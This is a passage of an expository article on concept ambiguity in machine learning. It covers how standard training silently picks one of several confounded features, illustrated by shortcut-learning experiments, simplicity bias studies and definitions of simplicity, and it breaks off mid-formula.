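# Why standard training resolves concept ambiguity silently and with high confidence

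## When the training data fit two concepts equally well

Concept ambiguity occurs in machine learning when the training data fit two or more concepts equally well, but those concepts disagree about other possible inputs. Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of written rules. People collect inputs, label each one with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The examples represent the concept people have in mind, called the intended concept. If the examples fit another concept equally well, the procedure cannot identify the intended one from the examples.

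A neural network is trained on images of red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B, and learns to sort them without a mistake. It is then shown a red square. The right answer is A if A meant "red", and B if A meant "circle". The training set contains no red squares or blue circles, so there is no label to show which meaning is correct. Colour and shape are completely confounded, which means that they agree on every training example. The red square is a decoupled input because two features that always agreed in training now point to different labels.

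*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended concept.

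### Standard training, step by step

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A logit of 2 for A and −2 for B gives A a probability of about 98%. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so a gap of 4 always gives about 98% and a gap of zero gives 50%.

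Training begins with random weights. For each example, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.02 when that probability is 98%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and about 4 when it is 2%. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The size of the gradient on the correct class's logit is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so an example the network already classifies correctly with high confidence hardly changes the weights. After training, the developers measure accuracy, and sometimes calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), on held-out data, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

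A network with two weights, $a$ for color and $b$ for shape, shows how little the labels determine. Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let $s$ be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let the logit for A minus the logit for B be $ac + bs$. This difference is $a+b$ on a red circle and $-(a+b)$ on a blue square. The loss on every training image is therefore $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which depends only on the sum of the weights.

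| Weight on colour ($a$) | Weight on shape ($b$) | Loss on each training image | Probability of A for a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 98% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |

All three settings also get every held-out image right, since those images are red circles and blue squares too. Lee and colleagues generalize this point by defining the ε-optimal set as all functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. For small ε, any two members make nearly the same predictions on data from that distribution, so neither the training set nor a validation set from the same source can distinguish them.

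Only the last of the three settings gives an output that reflects the conflict, and its loss is no lower than that of the others. Gradient descent from $a = b = 0$ would still reach it, because colour and shape have equal strength in this toy example and the two weights grow at the same rate. A network that takes in pixels has no such built-in balance, and it usually comes to rely on whichever feature is simpler for it.

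### Complete confounding and correlation with exceptions

Most research on shortcuts deals with an easier problem. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that existing methods largely assume the training set includes some labelled examples that break the pattern, and give those examples more weight. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land birds and water birds, most birds appear against a matching background but a few do not.

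Suppose that 10 images in a training set of 1,000 are red squares with label B. A network that relies on colour alone, with a logit gap of 4, now has a loss of about 4 on each of those ten images, and its average loss rises from 0.018 to 0.058. The loss does not rise for a network that relies on shape, so the labels favour shape. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this share of conflicting examples, here 1%, as a basic quantity of the problem and describes it as something a learner can exploit to avoid the spurious feature. A network may fail to exploit it, for instance by keeping the colour rule and memorising the ten exceptions, but the evidence is in the data, and a developer who looks through the errors can find it.

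When no training example separates the two concepts, there is no difference in loss between them, so every remedy that works by amplifying that difference fails. Daniels and colleagues define the complete case as one where the concepts have a correlation of exactly 1 in the training distribution and below 1 in the distribution the network is later used on. They call the share of later inputs on which the concepts disagree the mix rate. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because a million red circles carry no more information about red squares than ten do. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) presents a related theorem about invariant learning, a family of methods that compare data from several environments and look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Under this theorem, if the environments do not differ detectably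 in how the spurious feature behaves, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

### The tank fable and inductive ambiguity

The best-known illustration of concept ambiguity is a story that is probably untrue. In a common telling, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network sorted both the training and held-out photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures. Someone then noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones.

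*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions of the story going back to 1992. In some, the photos with tanks were taken in sun, and in others under cloud. In one the giveaway is the time of day, and in another it is the way a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural network research. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credit Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus with a version about telling Soviet tanks from American ones, but the 1992 Dreyfus text describes woods with and without tanks. A footnote in the agenda gives a better-sourced example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told the group that his laboratory had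 once trained a classifier on microscope slides of different bugs. It did remarkably well because the laboratory had prepared the slides for each type on a different day, and the size of the bubbles in the slides varied with the day.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman reproduced the tank fable in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, to distinguish pictures of tanks on bright days from pictures of forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly. They then took 30 random pictures from a set with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, and ranked them by the classifier's certainty that a tank was present. The tank end of the ranking had more pictures without a tank than with one. Because they chose the pictures to reproduce the confound, the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often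 it happens in practice.

In the Arbital article *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) drew a research problem from the fable. He observed that a person looking through the labelled photographs might see that the labels could mean tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and could then ask which was right. He defined an inductive ambiguity as a case where more than one simple concept fits the data, "even if some of those concepts are much simpler than others". Brightness is by far the simplest of the three, so a learner that gave most of its probability to the simplest explanation would miss the ambiguity. Yudkowsky wanted a learner that would detect when several fairly simple boundaries separate the data and check with the user.

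This differs from the more familiar problem of locating a boundary with as few questions as possible. Yudkowsky imagined a learner that has settled on brightness and asks about borderline cases by showing the user random fields of pixels at middling levels of light. The user, with no idea what was going on, would answer "not tanks", and the learner would refine the wrong concept by concluding that tanks require bright sunlight.

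One commenter on Arbital doubted that induction was the difficulty. They argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about the two candidate classifications, so the hard part would be making it care about asking. The reply was that a system that must learn by induction what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on having that knowledge at every earlier step. The objection hardly applies to an image classifier trained only on coloured shapes, because such a network has no model of the person who labelled them.

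The problem of noticing ambiguity has been solved for very simple learners. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) explains a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). For each new input, the learner either gives an answer or reports that the input is ambiguous and receives a label. It fails if an answer is off by more than a set tolerance. It can succeed by keeping every model that has done well so far and reporting an ambiguity wherever those models disagree by more than the tolerance. Given the coloured shapes, it would keep both the colour rule and the shape rule, find that they conflict on the red square, and request a label, which would eliminate one of the rules. The guarantee requires a small finite set of models or a low-dimensional linear class, and the true model has to be among them. Standard training of a large network meets neither condition, and it produces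 a single model, so there are no others to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues remark that neural networks do not identify ambiguities by default.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI studied this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it as the ability to take a concept from a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one. This becomes necessary when features that used to occur together no longer do, which they call "model splintering". For example, doctors could once define death as the stopping of the heart, because everything else about death followed from it, but that definition stopped working as heart surgery advanced.

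The group's approach is to produce several candidate concepts and let a person choose. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the data equally well. When they moved the coin to random places, a standard agent would run past it and jump against the far wall. It collected the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a policy of always heading right. Their own agent used unrewarded experience from the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward. A human picked one, which provided a single bit of information, and after further training on that hypothesis the agent collected the coin in 72% of levels.

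The method requires unlabelled inputs. Daniels and colleagues train two or more classifiers that must all fit the labelled data, and push them to disagree confidently on the unlabelled inputs where they already disagree most. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explained why those inputs matter, using images of one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of concepts fit. The concepts worth telling apart depend on which features stop appearing together in later inputs.

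Standard training uses no such inputs and keeps only one candidate concept. If a network trained on red circles and blue squares has learned to classify by colour, it may give a red square a 98% probability of being A, the same figure it gives a red circle. The training labels support the answer for the red circle, but no label supports using colour rather than shape to classify the red square, and the network's output doesn't show this difference.

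## Which feature networks choose in controlled experiments

To find out which concept a network has learned, researchers train it on data in which several features predict the label, then test it on inputs in which those features no longer go together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reports such a test with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had learned the locations of the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the label.

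At least three rules fit those pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would normally sort by shape, but as Geirhos and colleagues point out, no network could infer that from the training data. The network used location. It was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel, so it only needed to add the brightness in two corners and subtract the brightness in the other two. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The choice therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

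Geirhos and colleagues grouped a wide range of separately described failures under the term "shortcut learning." One classifier recognized cows by the grass around them. Another, built to detect pneumonia, identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), separates shortcuts that exist in the world, such as water behind water birds, from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature on every picture of a water bird. It also counts features that correlate perfectly with the label as shortcuts, the case that matters for concept ambiguity.

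### Slabs and collages

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit the data with the simplest function available. Each synthetic example is a list of numbers, usually 50, and any one of them is enough to determine the label. A feature is simpler if fewer cuts along the number line separate the classes. A "linear" feature needs only one cut, at zero, because one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1. In a "k-slab" feature, the classes alternate in k separate bands, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts, which is four for a 5-slab feature and six for a 7-slab feature.

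They also made collages from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every collage in one class has a 0 above a car, and every collage in the other has a 1 above a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are completely confounded.

To see which feature a trained network used, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time. In each test example, they replaced that feature's value with the value from another example picked at random and left everything else unchanged. The scrambled feature still takes its usual values, but they are now unrelated to the label. The researchers then computed the AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs rank examples of one class above examples of the other. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

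| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with the simple feature scrambled | AUC with all complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear | 49 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One linear | 249 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 249 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Vehicle photograph | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

Scrambling 249 features at once made no difference to the ranking, while scrambling the one simple feature destroyed it. Networks ignored the 5-slab feature when a linear feature was present, but relied on it when the alternatives were 7-slab features. Whether they used a feature depended on how simple it was compared with the others in the same dataset.

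The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Without the digits, the image classifier GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. The digits allow 100%, so the comparison in the collages is slightly uneven, but the slab data have no such gap.

The appendices to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* report similar results under many variations. The collage result held for four image architectures and three pairings of digits with vehicles, including planes and ships. On the slab data, the AUC with the simple feature scrambled stayed between 0.495 and 0.502 for four activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) combined with three versions of gradient descent. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training,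 made no difference, and neither did making the initial random weights ten times larger or smaller.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units. One of the $d$ input coordinates is a linear feature, one is a 3-slab feature, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, each unit's weight on the linear coordinate is close to $2/\sqrt{k}$, while its weight on the slab coordinate has hardly moved from its small initial value. The ratio of the linear weight to the slab weight grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem uses a loss other than cross-entropy, so it supports the experiments but does not strictly cover standard training.

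In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. The linear feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while each of 49 7-slab features was 100% predictive. They searched over 180 combinations of training settings and chose the best by validation accuracy. The networks still relied only on the linear feature, even though some training labels contradicted it, and scored about 95% on test data. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training data, which is more than the linear feature allows, because they had memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 features that would have explained all of them.

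Another procedure may still find the harder solution. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) obtained networks that do use the vehicle half of the digit and vehicle collages. It did this by taking the top-ranked components of its analysis as the most important features.

### The card-sorting test

Slabs make it easy to count cuts, but they don't resemble the features people use to describe objects. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more familiar features. They based their design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between sorting rules.

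The images came from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position, with colour added. With three classes, every training image in the first class has the first colour, shape, size and orientation, and the other two classes follow the same pattern, so the four cues are completely confounded. The test set contains every combination of the cues. If a small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it used.

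For each cue, the researchers computed the share of test images on which the network gave the answer indicated by that cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue, because a randomly picked shape, for example, indicates the same answer as the colour a third of the time. No network can score 100% on two cues, because they indicate different answers on most test images.

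Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each from ten random starting points. All three architectures scored near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on every other cue, so they used only colour. ResNet20 also used some scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the confounded set, scale became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same. This order matches their estimates of how large a network each cue requires.

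Removing a known shortcut from the training data may therefore just lead the network to use another one. If the intended concept were orientation, a developer who removed the colour shortcut would get a network that sorts by size.

The results were less extreme for photographs of faces. With age, gender and ethnicity confounded, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue came close to explaining their answers. The three cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on confounded images, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used some feature nobody had labelled. The method can only detect features that the researchers thought of and varied.

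People tend to make a different choice. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) describe a task in which a learner sees objects named "dax" and "fep" whose colour and shape always vary together, and then has to name an object with the colour of one and the shape of the other. Based on earlier work in psychology, they expect people to go by shape. To measure a learner's feature bias, they treat one feature as correct and subtract 0.5 from the learner's accuracy on the new combination, which gives a score from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero meaning no preference. When they gave networks two equally strong features, the coordinates of a point in the plane, the average bias over 20 runs was zero. A consistent preference therefore requires some difference between the features.

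### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that this difference is often visible before training begins. They made images of objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and passed them through networks with random weights. They then trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. In one architecture, AlexNet, the decoder could read colour perfectly from an untrained layer.

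In the next experiment, networks were trained on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape when those two were confounded, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two were confounded. The same features had been easier to decode before training. In some layers, training made the other feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted every label correctly, but it often remained partly decodable. Decoding shows what information is present in a network, but not which information determines its answers.

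A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen directly measured which features networks used. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half carried a hard one, which required comparing bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, then made each feature uninformative in turn to see how much the network depended on the other. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. They had just 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

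In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named two competing properties of features. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data from two hidden values, a "core" feature $z_c$ and a "shortcut" feature $z_s$, and defined each feature's predictivity as the probability that its sign matches the label. They raised a feature's availability by multiplying its contribution to the input by a larger factor, or lowered it by passing the feature through extra nonlinear layers.

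Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable if the shortcut carries real information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance here means how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature across a grid of 900 test points. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. The bias also appeared in images where the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each indicated the label. ResNet18, another convolutional network, relied too much on whichever object covered more pixels.

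Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, but that probably depends on the data. Each feature was wrong on some of the training examples, and those examples push a linear model towards the right weighting. When the features are completely confounded, there are no such examples to correct the model. If colour enters the introduction's linear two-weight network as +3 or −3 while shape stays at +1 or −1, each step of gradient descent from zero changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. The colour weight also multiplies a number three times as large, so colour contributes nine times as much as shape to the logit gap. When the gap on a red circle reaches 4, colour supplies 3.6 of it and shape 0.4. On a red square the gap is then 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, which gives A a probability of 96%, compared with 50% when the features had equal strengths.

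For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that rises with its predictivity. In a two-layer network with ReLU units, the most common kind, the difference in sensitivity to the two features has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

So the feature with the larger product of availability and predictivity has more influence, and if two features are equally predictive, the more available one does. The derivation assumes a very wide network and makes several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative. It gives the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

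Which feature a network chooses can also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares the number of bits needed to describe a rule with the number needed to describe the examples it gets wrong. A complicated rule takes more bits to state, but an unreliable one needs more bits for its errors as the dataset grows, so an ideal learner should switch to the more reliable feature once the dataset is large enough. The noisier the shortcut, the sooner this happens. The paper also measures the dataset size at which trained networks switch, and concludes that the theory captures the main factors. The argument doesn't apply to a completely confounded shortcut, because it makes no errors on the training data.

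### Starting from the harder feature

All these networks began with random weights. The appendices to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah and colleagues, report what happened when a network had already learned a complex feature. The researchers first trained a network on 7-slab features alone, then replaced a 7-slab feature it did not use with a linear feature and continued training. The network still relied somewhat on the slab features but also began to use the linear feature, although it could already classify the data without it. When they started instead from an equal mixture of these trained weights and random ones, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

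Scimeca and colleagues ran a similar test with coloured shapes. They trained ResNet20 to sort by shape, scale or orientation, using labels that made the intended feature unambiguous. They then shifted the network's weights in a random direction and retrained it on the confounded images. The larger the shift, the more the retrained network tended to sort by colour. A network that initially sorted by colour returned to doing so even after a large shift. On faces, the retrained networks did not return to any clear cue.

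Earlier training can therefore protect a harder feature, but only partly. Many image classifiers start from pretrained weights, so which features are easy for them depends on what they have already learned.

### Artificial datasets and natural images

One objection is that researchers designed these datasets to produce the failure. Reviewers raised it when Shah and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, which published the reviews. One reviewer called most of the settings toy models and doubted how much they reveal about real data. Another argued that someone can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm biased towards simplicity will fail, and that the paper had to show its datasets were realistic. The same reviewer asked whether digits are necessarily simpler than photographs of vehicles. A third was enthusiastic and found the strength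 of the effect surprising.

Earlier experiments used artificial datasets, in which features are easy to define, because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Complete confounding is also hard to verify in ordinary photographs, because nobody has a list of everything that predicts the label. The second reviewer's argument counts against the claim that simplicity bias harms accuracy in general, since that depends on which datasets occur in practice. But it does not explain why such different architectures, trained from many random starting points, relied on the same feature when others fit equally well.

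Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way on natural images. They used ResNet18 on Waterbirds, with the bird itself 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier, so the network relied on the background more than the statistics justified. When they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking out the background's colour, accuracy on the bird rose. They also found that networks trained on photographs of faces to predict whether annotators had called a person attractive relied too heavily on whether the person was smiling.

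More recent work on Waterbirds supports this but shows that availability is hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates its own measure of availability from a mathematical approximation of the network. A shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label also had higher availability. The measure missed a second shortcut, which the network learned more slowly. Availability also rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label, so the measure does not fully separate availability from correlation.

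Most studies of simplicity bias use small models or controllable tasks, as Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) observe in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They adjusted the strength of the bias in CLIP models and measured it by comparing the models' sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in an image. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different source than the training data but were less resistant to images altered to fool them. A simple feature can be the one that still holds in new conditions, so a preference for simplicity is not always a preference for shortcuts. The study did not test completely confounded features, so it doesn't show which of them a CLIP model would choose.

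The ranking of particular features is less stable than the preference for available ones. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour information from images and measured how much networks depended on each. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied mostly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Researchers had commonly held for years that these networks classify mainly by texture. Much of the evidence for that view came from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The order also changed with the type of image: models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, while medical models relied more on colour and models for satellite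 and aerial images relied more on texture. The order that Hermann and Lampinen found in drawings of coloured objects is therefore a poor guide to which shortcut a medical classifier will learn.

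## What "simple" means for a network

The networks in these experiments usually relied on the simpler or more available feature, but researchers use those words for several properties. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions of simplicity and finds no consensus among them. Paren argues that all seven reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, so they should mostly agree outside carefully constructed cases. Those cases help to show which property determines the feature a network relies on.

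### Four definitions and a test case

Shah and colleagues ranked their slab features by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. More generally, this is the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Its pieces are easy to count for slabs but hard to count for almost any other kind of feature.

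The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule that turns inputs into labels is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the rule. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers estimate it, for example from how much a standard compression method shrinks the list of the rule's outputs.

The parameter share of a function $f$ is the probability $P(f)$ that a network with randomly set weights computes $f$. By this definition, a function is simple if many weight settings produce it.

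Simplicity can also mean that a feature is strong in the input or easy to extract from it. Hermann and colleagues varied this kind of simplicity by changing a feature's availability, and Hermann and Lampinen measured it by applying decoders to untrained networks.

The two-weight network from the introduction shows how these definitions differ. Suppose again that colour enters as +3 or −3 and shape as +1 or −1. The network fits the training images whenever $3a + b$ is positive, and it sorts by colour if $3a - b$ is also positive. If the weights $a$ and $b$ come from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 80% of the settings that fit the training images sort by colour.

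| Definition | Colour compared with shape |
|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Tie: one cut each |
| Description length | Tie: each rule checks the sign of one number |
| Share of random weights | Colour, 80% to 20% |
| Strength in the input | Colour, 3 to 1 |

Gradient descent starting from zero learns the colour rule every time. Counting cuts or bits can't explain this, because the two rules tie on both measures. More random weight settings produce the colour rule than the other rule, but gradient descent picks colour more consistently than random sampling would.

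In the slab data, every coordinate covers roughly the same range of values, so no feature is much larger than the others. Networks still relied on the feature that needed the fewest cuts. A definition of simplicity based on strength therefore has to include how hard a feature is to extract.

Some researchers measure the simplicity of the whole trained network instead. Morwani and colleagues call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs. Others measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Chang and colleagues point out that such measures can't distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. A line with a slope of 10 changes ten times as fast as one with a slope of 1, but it is just as straight. So they compared the network's sensitivity to coarse detail with its sensitivity to fine detail. As they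 strengthened the simplicity bias of one CLIP model, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older sensitivity measure stayed at about 0.31.

### Random weights and short descriptions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, connected parameter share to description length. They used a bound from algorithmic information theory:

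$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound holds when the procedure that turns weights into functions is simple compared with those functions, and when many weight settings give the same function. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a network favours any functions, and a function with a short description can still be rare.

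Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). If all of them were equally likely, random sampling would almost never produce the same one twice. They sampled up to ten billion weight settings and found that some functions appeared repeatedly, all of them with low complexity. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function appears about once in every 89 settings.

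A simple function can fall far below the limit, as a smaller network shows. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) examines a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, with seven inputs and no constant term. One function it can compute copies the last input, so its list of outputs reads 0101 and so on. This function needs one cut and a very short description, but it is considerably rarer than the most common functions. The perceptron outputs 0 for every input whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens once in 128 settings. To copy the last input, it needs six negative weights and a positive last weight larger in magnitude than the other six combined, which is a few hundred times less likely.

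These probabilities describe networks before any training. To test whether the bias affects what a trained network learns, Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). In networks with tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution makes complicated functions more common. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. A learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

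Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. But it was still too weak, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The normal bias roughly cancels this growth, so even a modest reduction lets complicated functions dominate.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also reported that two variants of gradient descent found individual functions about as often as an approximation to random sampling among the functions that fit, though with some scatter. The researchers could not include plain gradient descent because it never reached zero error on this task.

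### Parity

Parity functions have short descriptions but are hard to learn. A parity function adds up a chosen subset of its input bits and outputs whether the total is odd. If 11 of 22 input bits are relevant, specifying which ones takes fewer than 20 bits of information, and the rest of the program is short. But flipping any relevant bit flips the answer. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), earlier experiments found that transformers favour functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit does, and other work found that they have trouble with parity.

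Paren trained fully connected networks and transformers on the same parity functions. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network reliably learned parity on 22 bits. The transformer reached only about 60% test accuracy, barely better than guessing, despite ten times as many training steps. The two networks also differed in size, learning rate and regularization, so the attention mechanism may not be the only cause. But the function's description was equally short for both networks and only one learned it, so how simple a function is for a network depends on the network.

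### How many parameters each cue needs

Scimeca and colleagues used description length to explain why their networks preferred colour. They couldn't calculate a cue's Kolmogorov complexity, so they estimated it from the size of the network needed to learn the cue. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on labels that followed one cue alone, and recorded how many parameters the network needed to bring its training error below 1%. They also estimated the size of each cue's basin of attraction, the region of weight space from which training on the confounded images leads to a network that uses that cue. Their estimate was how far they could shift a network's weights in the retraining experiment before it stopped returning to its original cue.

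| Cue | Parameters needed | Preference of ResNet20 | Size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1st | Largest |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2nd | Third |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3rd | Second |
| Orientation | Over 273,000 | 4th | Smallest |

The figure for orientation is a lower limit, because no network tested fully learned the orientation labels. Basin sizes match the order of preference less well than parameter counts do, since networks prefer scale to shape even though shape has the larger basin.

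Scimeca and colleagues also plotted the loss around solutions for each cue and found it flatter and wider around colour than around orientation. They then built curved paths through weight space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, keeping the loss on the confounded images near zero throughout. Networks along the path sorted by colour until close to the orientation end and then switched quickly. Both results suggest that colour solutions are more abundant, as the bound would predict if colour has the shorter description. But one path or a few random directions cover very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the evidence on volume is indirect.

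The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of description length. A few lines of code could calculate the angle of a square on a black background, so the Kolmogorov complexity of orientation is probably small. The figure of 273,000 reflects how hard orientation is for ResNet20, which is a different property but more relevant to the network's choice.

### When a complicated feature is worth its cost

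The trade-off in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, between the bits that state a rule and the bits that correct its errors, has a simple formula. For $N$ labelled images, the total cost of a rule $p$, leaving out any randomness in the labels that no rule could predict, is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

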